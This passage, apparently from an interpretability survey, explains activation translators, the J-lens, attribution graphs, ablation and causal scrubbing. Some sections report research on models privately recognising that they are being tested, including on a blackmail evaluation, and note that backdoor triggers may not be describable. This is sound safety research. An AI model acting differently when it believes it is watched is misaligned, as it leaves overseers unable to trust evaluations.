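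The researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should disrupt a code hidden in the wording, but the reconstruction score fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the text.

A description can get the general meaning right and still get details wrong. For example, if it names the wrong king of the right dynasty, the reconstructor may still recover nearly all of the activation, because the activation mostly reflects the dynasty. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can infer plausible details that the activation does not contain and add them to the description. Even at an FVE of 0.8, a fifth of the variance is unexplained, and that fifth may be important.

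### How accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 system improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model that read the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests show that the descriptions preserve true information from the activations, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the input would miss.

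False statements remained common. The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract claims about the input from each description and check them against the text. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while the reconstructions kept improving, which is the clearest sign that a better reconstruction does not mean a more truthful description.

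Two checks help to separate true claims from false ones. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description also damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. The researchers could verify claims about the input by comparing them with the input, but they had no similar way to verify claims about the model's internal processing, which matter most. It is therefore an assumption that the checks work for those claims too.

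The researchers looked for indirect evidence for some of those claims. The system had described Opus 4.6 as planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit and its rhymes with a mouse and its rhymes, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When they added it with enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often ended on "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the verses were garbled. In the odd-number experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This result is more convincing because the edit did not mention the numbers the model went on to choose.

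### Unwritten signs that a model is being tested

Translated activations may so far be most useful for finding cases where a model internally represents a situation as a test but does not write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of many Opus 4.6 transcripts, translated the activations, and flagged a transcript if an automated grader judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two researchers checked the grader on 186 descriptions and agreed with it 97% of the time.

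Flagging a transcript on the basis of any one of 50 descriptions makes false alarms a serious concern. If each description independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false mention, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by accident. The researchers therefore needed a comparison with ordinary use. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In ten of 16 sets of evaluation transcripts, more than 5% were flagged, and in seven of those ten sets the model never mentioned a test in writing.

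They also tried to change the hidden state to see whether the measurement changed with it. Pushing the activations toward the representation of being tested raised the flagged share, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This is about as good a check as possible, since nobody can observe the hidden state directly. It supports comparisons between conditions, but it doesn't show that a flagged share of 20% means the model treated 20% of the transcripts as tests.

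The method can also miss a model's recognition that it is being tested. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the translated activations did. The 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model wrote about the test, and even translations of activations right next to that passage often didn't mention it. Translations that don't mention a test are therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

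Anthropic now reports scores based on internal readings for its newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the awareness made the model look safer than it is.

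### What one activation cannot show

Each description covers one position at one layer. In an auditing exercise with a deliberately flawed model, the root cause of the flaw appeared in descriptions from just before the middle layer but not in those from a later layer. The method also can't show how the network combines representations across layers or which algorithm it runs. In the capital-city example, a description might include France and Paris but not how the model got from one to the other.

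Some information in a model's activations may be impossible to translate into words. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure how serious this limit is.

The computation required also forces researchers to be selective. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. Agents often produce more than that in one task. Training a pair for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

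### The J-lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a simpler readout, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which produces a ranked list of words instead of a paragraph. It builds on an older method, the logit lens. A transformer uses a table of weights to turn its final activations into token scores, and the logit lens applies that table to the activations from a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there. But later layers still change the activations, so a direction that stands for "Spanish" in the middle of the model may not match the one that produces the word "Spanish" at the end.

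The J-lens corrects for this with a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how small changes in the middle-layer list affect the final one. If raising the third number in the middle list by 0.01 raises the fifth number in the final list by 0.02, the matching entry in the table is 2. With h for the middle-layer activation, J for the Jacobian, norm for the model's final rescaling step and U for its table of output weights, the score of each word comes from

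scores = U · norm(Jh).

The highest-scoring words are the reading. They show which words the activation pushes the model toward, including words it may never write.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small, changing set of representations in a language model and compares them to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning. The researchers searched for representations that the model could put into words, and found that these words named concepts it was working with. The words did not simply repeat the input or predict the next token. The researchers then tested for other properties of a workspace, including use in flexible reasoning. Those results are stronger evidence for a workspace than the model's ability to report the words, because the researchers selected the representations for that ability.

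Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which intervening on the J-lens representation of Spanish disrupted the model's ability to report the language and reason about it, but left its automatic processing of Spanish intact. The J-lens had evidently identified a representation with a causal role in reporting and reasoning, but the model also had another way of using the same fact, which the intervention did not affect. A fact can therefore be missing from the J-lens reading and still be used in the computation.

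The results have some outside support. The commentaries that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's replication of some findings on an open-weight model. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is less independent than the replication because they discussed the work with Anthropic over several rounds while the company was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions.

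The J-lens has less room for invention than a natural language autoencoder because no second language model writes the reading, but it can still mislead. The Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, and the effects of large ones may differ. The J-lens also produces only single tokens, so a concept without its own token can appear only through related words. Without a sentence around it, a word like "Spanish" could refer to the language of the input, the language of the coming reply or a person mentioned in the text. Interventions can show that a particular reading matters in a particular setting, but they don't show how often readings are wrong in general.

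| Trace | What it shows | What it omits | How researchers check its truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Intermediate results and arguments that the model puts into text, some of which later steps depend on | Computation within a pass, and influences that the model does not mention | Alter the text to see whether the answer depends on it; add a hint and count how often the reasoning discloses it; score a monitor on known misbehaviour |
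| Natural language autoencoder | A readable description of one activation, including themes absent from the model's output | The algorithm, other layers and positions, and anything the verbaliser cannot put into words | Compare claims with the input; look for repetition across tokens; edit the description and test the effect; change the hidden state and see whether the reading follows |
| J-lens | Words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, even if it never writes them | Relations between the words, concepts without their own token, and routes that bypass these representations | Change the representation and test report, reasoning and automatic processing separately; repeat the experiment on other models |

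## What attribution graphs show of a computation and what they leave out

A translated activation may mention both Dallas and Texas without showing whether the model used one to get to the other. Researchers investigate this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. The best known method for drawing them comes from two Anthropic papers of March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024.

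### Replacing the model with readable parts

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not what the next MLP does with them. A transcoder describes that step by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a much larger set of features of which only a few are active at once. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) proposed using transcoders to trace circuits because they let researchers connect features on either side of an MLP without going through its neurons.

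Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the model's running list at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₖ is the running list at layer k, the feature activations aₖ and the predicted MLP output ŷ at layer m are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₘ = the sum, over all layers k up to m, of Dₖₘaₖ.

E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs and penalises the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

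A replacement model keeps the original model's attention heads and uses these predictions in place of every MLP. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which made it fairly hard.

Agreement on half the prompts is not enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each transcoder prediction and the true MLP output, and add it back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the rescaling steps and the attention patterns, so each head combines the earlier positions in the same proportions as in the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's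 output on that prompt. It would do so however poor the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

Freezing these parts leaves the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinear steps. The direct influence of one feature on another is therefore a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The weight between two features covers every route from one to the other that doesn't pass through a third. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The sum of all such contributions is the feature's total input before the threshold.

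The finished graph contains the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the size of each influence, ignoring its sign, and scale the influences so that those entering each node sum to 1. With A for the resulting table,

B = A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the influence along paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten.

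### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same within a single pass, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

The researchers labelled the features in the graph by looking at texts on which they were active, then grouped related features. One group was active for Dallas and another for Texas. Two more, labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin", made particular output words more likely. Dallas features activated Texas features, which promoted "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" group. The word "capital" contributed through "say a capital". Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin", a shortcut that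 operated alongside the two-step route through Texas.

To check this in the original model, the researchers inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" mostly unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model name something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

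The swap is good evidence for an intermediate Texas step, since nothing in the prompt refers to California or Sacramento. It doesn't show how much of the normal answer depends on that step and how much on the shortcut.

### Measurements and judgements

Researchers measure the feature activations and the effects of interventions. They also measure the connection strengths, but in the corrected replacement model. The labels, the groups and the choice of nodes for the final diagram are the researchers' interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues didn't score how well their simplified diagrams account for the output, because they had deliberately left out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features indicating that a prompt is about mathematics.

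Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the interventions, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But they also chose how strong to make each intervention, and they usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is also automatic, because with attention frozen, changing one feature is almost certain to change the next one as the graph predicts. The informative results are the effects on features further along and on the output. In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influences in the graph and the actual effects on other features.

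Feature labels can be wrong even when the task is simple. Two-digit addition is one of the few tasks that allow a complete check, because the researchers could examine each feature on all 10,000 possible problems. They had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but the check showed that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is a rough personal judgement about one model and prompts they selected. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that failing to find a problem this way would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

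### Two scores for a graph

An error node has no inputs, because its origin is unknown. Every path traced backwards from the output therefore ends at either a token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of the influence that comes from tokens:

replacement = influence from tokens ÷ (influence from tokens + influence from error nodes).

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node n, let c(n) be the share of its input that comes from features or tokens, and let I(n) be its influence on the output. Then

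completeness = sum of I(n) × c(n) over all nodes ÷ sum of I(n) over all nodes.

Suppose a graph is a single chain of three steps, and at each step 90% of the input comes from the previous node and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A longer chain would have the same completeness and a lower replacement score.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The ordinary transcoders' longer paths probably explain much of the difference in replacement score. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. Pruning also lowers the scores, because the influence of removed nodes then counts as error. For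 a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 in a graph of 236 nodes and 0.70 in the default graph of 55 nodes.

A high score doesn't mean anyone understands the graph. Both formulas count a feature as explained even if nobody can say what it represents, and neither lowers the score for the frozen attention patterns. Graph completeness differs from circuit completeness, which researchers measure by removing parts of the model.

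### Computation hidden in error nodes

Error nodes can obscure the whole explanation. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated the refusal features. The prompt was unlike typical text, which probably made the transcoder's predictions worse. This is a serious weakness for safety work, which often concerns unusual prompts.

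Larger and better transcoders would reduce the error, but Ameisen and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and several groups have since reproduced many of the original findings. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), however, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five organisations found that error nodes still often blocked the important circuits. They also trained transcoders for GPT-2 to match the original model's output more closely. The outputs became more similar, but the graphs explained slightly less of the computation, with the average replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

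*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) extends attribution graphs to conversations by using features that summarise a whole turn. In 300 test conversations of two, four or six turns, both scores were higher for longer conversations, but the reason is unknown. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or individual tokens may matter less in them, so the higher scores don't yet show that the method explains long conversations better.

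### Where attention chose to look

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head took information from one position rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits the interesting part, which is how the model found that word. Earlier work on induction heads had explained this kind of copying, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method was a step backwards in this respect.

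Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing step. Before a head divides its attention among positions, it computes a score for each by multiplying together the lists at the current position and the candidate position. Writing both lists as sums of features splits the score into pairs:

score = sum over all pairs i, j of aᵢbⱼ(fᵢ · Wgⱼ) + terms for error and bias.

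Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the current position, bⱼ and gⱼ are those of a feature at the candidate position, and W comes from the head's weights. The researchers list the largest terms and record which heads carried each connection in the graph.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" for these heads alone, the model stopped copying the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, which was active on 1945.

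The method also showed, surprisingly, that some of Haiku's attention heads respond when a colour and a fruit match, and others when they don't. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku appeared to use these heads rather than work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the question. Replacing the yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

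These are real gains, but the method has limitations. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so the influences through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. Error nodes also hid how the "correct answer" feature arose. A full account would also have to explain the competition between positions, since a head may attend to one word largely because something reduced its attention to another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which positions are matched into a small number of interpretable parts.

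### Features that stayed inactive

An ordinary attribution graph contains only active features, but an answer can also depend on features that were suppressed. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, but features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, someone has to notice that the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

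Such comparisons work when a researcher already suspects what might have happened instead. A general solution would have to find the relevant inactive features among tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that switch on. Attention tracing has helped only slightly. It includes negative influences on a head's scores, but researchers still have to pick out the important ones by hand.

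### One prompt at a time

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's group describe the graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To find a general algorithm, researchers would have to merge graphs from many prompts or study the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights connecting features. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, often because they linked features that were never active together and so never affected anything. Counting how often features are active together filters out many of these connections, but it also hides cases where one feature consistently prevents another from becoming active. When the researchers considered only features involved in two-digit addition, most connections fitted a readable scheme in which some features represented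 the approximate size of the sum and others its last digit. This is encouraging for narrow tasks whose inputs researchers can list in full, but most tasks have too many possible inputs to list.

### Labels and groups

Grouping is necessary because transcoders often split one idea among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. But grouping by hand is laborious, and two people might group the same features differently.

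*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) automates the interpretation of features for short factual prompts. Its program checks how each feature responds to four or five related prompts, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role and a name. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the other prompts it responded to various small words just before "capital", so the program classed it as a feature for saying "capital".

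In the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting graph had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human-made version. Much of the improvement may come from keeping more features, since the human-made version kept only 21.

The swap tests are more convincing. Birardi and Paulo replaced the groups for one state with those for another and checked whether the model named the new state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers and 4.2% when they used features chosen only for their influence. They raised the success rate by searching for the best strength and combination of groups for each pair, but they also searched for good settings for the controls. On a similar task about painters, the success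 rate was only 18.9%. The program has therefore narrowed the gap for some two-step factual questions, but its value for other kinds of reasoning is untested.

Some uses of attribution graphs may not require people to read them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) feeds statistics about graphs, including the influence of error nodes, to a classifier that checks steps of written reasoning. Such a classifier could be useful, but it would not make the graph an explanation of the computation.

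### A replacement that may compute differently

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could work differently from the model it imitates. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

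Attribution graphs may also misrepresent how models do arithmetic. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition contain features that act as entries in a lookup table. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's group suspect that transcoders break up such structures because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry.

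Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Training the replacement to respond to changes as the original does might help. Another option is to train a language model that needs no replacement. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. Making the weights sparser reduces the model's capability, though, and the approach doesn't explain existing models trained in the usual way.

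*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the transcoder by tracing the model's own neurons. It challenges the view that neurons are too mixed to be useful. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, which combines the neurons' values. Using the neurons themselves instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. This circuit of neurons was about as compact as one made of SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but Arora and colleagues point out that the earlier test discarded all weakly active neurons rather than tracing influence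 through every neuron.

Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups much like those in Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

Neuron tracing avoids the error nodes that an imperfect dictionary introduces, and the components it finds are part of the original model. But it still freezes attention and approximates influence linearly, so the connections need testing. The group labels are also imprecise. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The simplified diagram omits more than 200 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably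 full neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily, and report that ADAG, their later automated system, makes substantial progress on this problem.

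## Whether a circuit really explains a behaviour

Arora and colleagues tested their circuits of neurons by setting every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and checking whether the model still chose the right verb. Most claims about circuits rest on some version of this test. It is a sensible first check, but a circuit can pass it and still omit much of what the model does. The score also depends heavily on seemingly minor technical choices.

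### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the right name a higher score than the other name on 99.3% of such prompts, and the average difference is 3.56.

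The paper identifies a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it causes a third group, the name mover heads, to attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers ablated all the other heads. They replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They didn't ablate the MLPs, so the circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute. Without the MLPs after the first layer, the model can't do the task at all.

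Their three criteria are still the standard vocabulary. Let F be the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, M the whole model and C the circuit, which runs with everything outside it ablated. C \ K is the circuit after the researchers also remove a set of parts K. Then

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for K = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

minimality score of part v = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

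A circuit is faithful if the first number is small, and complete if the second is small for every set K of its parts. It is minimal if, for every part v, the third number is large for some choice of K.

A circuit can be faithful and still be incomplete. Suppose a model has two identical parts, P and Q, and answers correctly if either of them works. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A researcher who has found only P proposes it as the circuit. Ablating Q changes nothing, so F(M) and F(C) are both 1 and the circuit is perfectly faithful. But if we remove P from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has Q and scores 1. The incompleteness is therefore 1, the maximum.

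The right explanation includes both P and Q, but removing P alone doesn't change the score, so P looks unnecessary. The minimality formula therefore lets researchers remove something else first. Once Q is gone, removing P lowers the score from 1 to 0.

The real circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's lead. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the lead. Completeness was harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random sets, or a whole group of heads at a time, revealed no serious problem. But when the researchers built sets one head at a time to maximise incompleteness, it reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire lead. They couldn't say what the heads in these sets had in common.

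They also tried a circuit with fewer heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so anyone who went by faithfulness alone would have chosen it over the fuller circuit. Removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

Later work found that published circuits could also be too large. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six of them. For two of the six, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

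### Backups and opponents

Two kinds of heads are missing from the simpler circuit, and both distort ablation scores. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally copy the name to the output took over. This is the self-repair that Rohin Shah mentioned. Wang and colleagues suspect it comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

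The name movers do most of the copying in a normal run, but removing them and measuring the damage would suggest that they hardly matter. Ablation measures what a model can do without a component, which may be a poor guide to what the component does when it is present.

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lower the score of the right name. They speculate that these heads make the model less confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Heads like these can make a poor circuit look perfect. Suppose the helpful heads add 5 to the right name's lead and the opposing heads subtract 2, for a total of 3. A circuit with no opposing heads and only enough helpful heads to add 3 would match the model exactly. A circuit with all the helpful heads and no opposing heads would get 167% of the model's lead, although it is arguably the better explanation.

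### What to put in place of a removed part

The three usual replacement values can give very different scores. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls the methods zero, mean and resample ablation. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another, random input.

Suppose a head outputs 4 in sentences about a man and 6 in sentences about a woman, with equal numbers of each. The rest of the model subtracts 5 and uses the result as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". The right pronoun's logit is always higher by 1, and the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer) is 0.31. Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0, so the model gives "he" a high probability in every sentence and the loss rises to 2.51. Setting the output to its mean of 5 makes the two pronouns equally likely, and the loss is 0.69. Resampling replaces the output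 with one from a random sentence, which is misleading half the time, and the loss is 0.81. All three methods remove the same information, but zero ablation makes the head look several times as important as the others do.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling because the model then receives only values that the component really produces, whereas zero and the mean may never occur in normal use. An appendix adds that zero and mean ablation can trigger self-repair. For example, a model trained with dropout might learn to use a backup whenever a certain module outputs zero. Zeroing the module would then activate the backup, so the module would look irrelevant. A resampled value would contain the wrong information but not activate the backup, so the model would use it and fail.

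Resampling has its own bias, as a commenter points out in the forum exchange *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*. It pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer, whereas mean ablation mostly removes the right one. The same exchange suggests zero ablation for researchers who want to know how to build a behaviour from scratch. On this view, the choice of ablation depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

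The inputs used for the replacement matter too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives the example of a model that must remember whether a variable in a program is a set or a string. If researchers swap activations only between two programs that use the same variable name, they will miss the part of the circuit that copies the name, because that part's activations are the same in both programs.

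### Causal scrubbing

These ablation tests check whether a set of components is sufficient for the behaviour, but not whether researchers have labelled each component's role correctly. Causal scrubbing also tests the labels. Researchers write their explanation as a diagram of simple steps and match each step to a part of the network. They then swap activations between inputs in every way that should preserve the behaviour if the explanation is right.

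In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the proposed explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Part C and the third number don't matter. One round of the test could go like this:

1. Choose a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "yes".
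2. For D, choose a random input with the same combined answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. On that new input, A's check succeeds and B's fails. For A, choose any input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, choose any input whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 8).
4. Give A the first number from its input and B the second number from its own. Fill in the numbers each is supposed to ignore from random inputs, and run C on a random input as well.
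5. Compute D and the output from these mismatched pieces, and compare the result with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

After many rounds, the researchers average the loss and calculate

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss),

where the shuffled loss comes from pairing the model's outputs with random inputs' answers. A score of 100% means that the swaps did no harm on average.

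Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and the most detailed version recovered 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail. A vague explanation can therefore easily outscore a detailed one, so scores are comparable only between explanations of similar detail.

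The results for induction heads were more troubling. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Redwood found that the simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of the loss on text where induction is likely to help, although Barez and colleagues call that account accurate for such a model. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, added more routes for information, and treated three earlier heads as a special case.

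The 86% figure is hard to interpret because the remaining 14% could be many trivial details or one important mechanism. A few months later, one of the method's authors wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret such numbers.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove an explanation right. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects. Swaps that help on some inputs and hurt on others can cancel out in the average. Scrambling opposing heads can also improve performance, which hides the damage from scrambling something the explanation left out. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever that would change the score most.

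### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes changes that should not affect the answer, while an interchange intervention makes a change that should produce a particular new answer. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* credits the theory behind interchange interventions to work by Geiger and colleagues in 2021 and 2022. The swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" was broadly similar, but in an interchange intervention researchers first write down a full algorithm and use it to predict the result of every swap.

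*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the ones and carrying a 1 to the tens if necessary, and researchers think they have found the features that store the carried digit.

1. They work out what the algorithm would do. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47 the carry is 0. Putting the carry from the second sum into the first gives 32.
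2. They run the network on 30 + 47 and save the values of the features in question.
3. They run the network on 17 + 25 but insert the saved values.
4. They check whether the network now answers 32.

The score is the share of input pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. An answer of 32 is good evidence because neither sum equals 32 and damage to the network would be unlikely to produce it. However, the method can test only the algorithms and locations that someone has proposed, and more than one algorithm may pass.

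### A common benchmark

For years, most papers proposed a new method and their own way of scoring it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, gives everyone the same tasks, models and measures, with a private test set and public leaderboards. It has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a model stores a given variable, such as the carried digit in addition.

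In the circuit track, each method ranks the connections in a model by importance. The researchers build circuits of increasing size from the ranking, from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them, and calculate for each

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅)).

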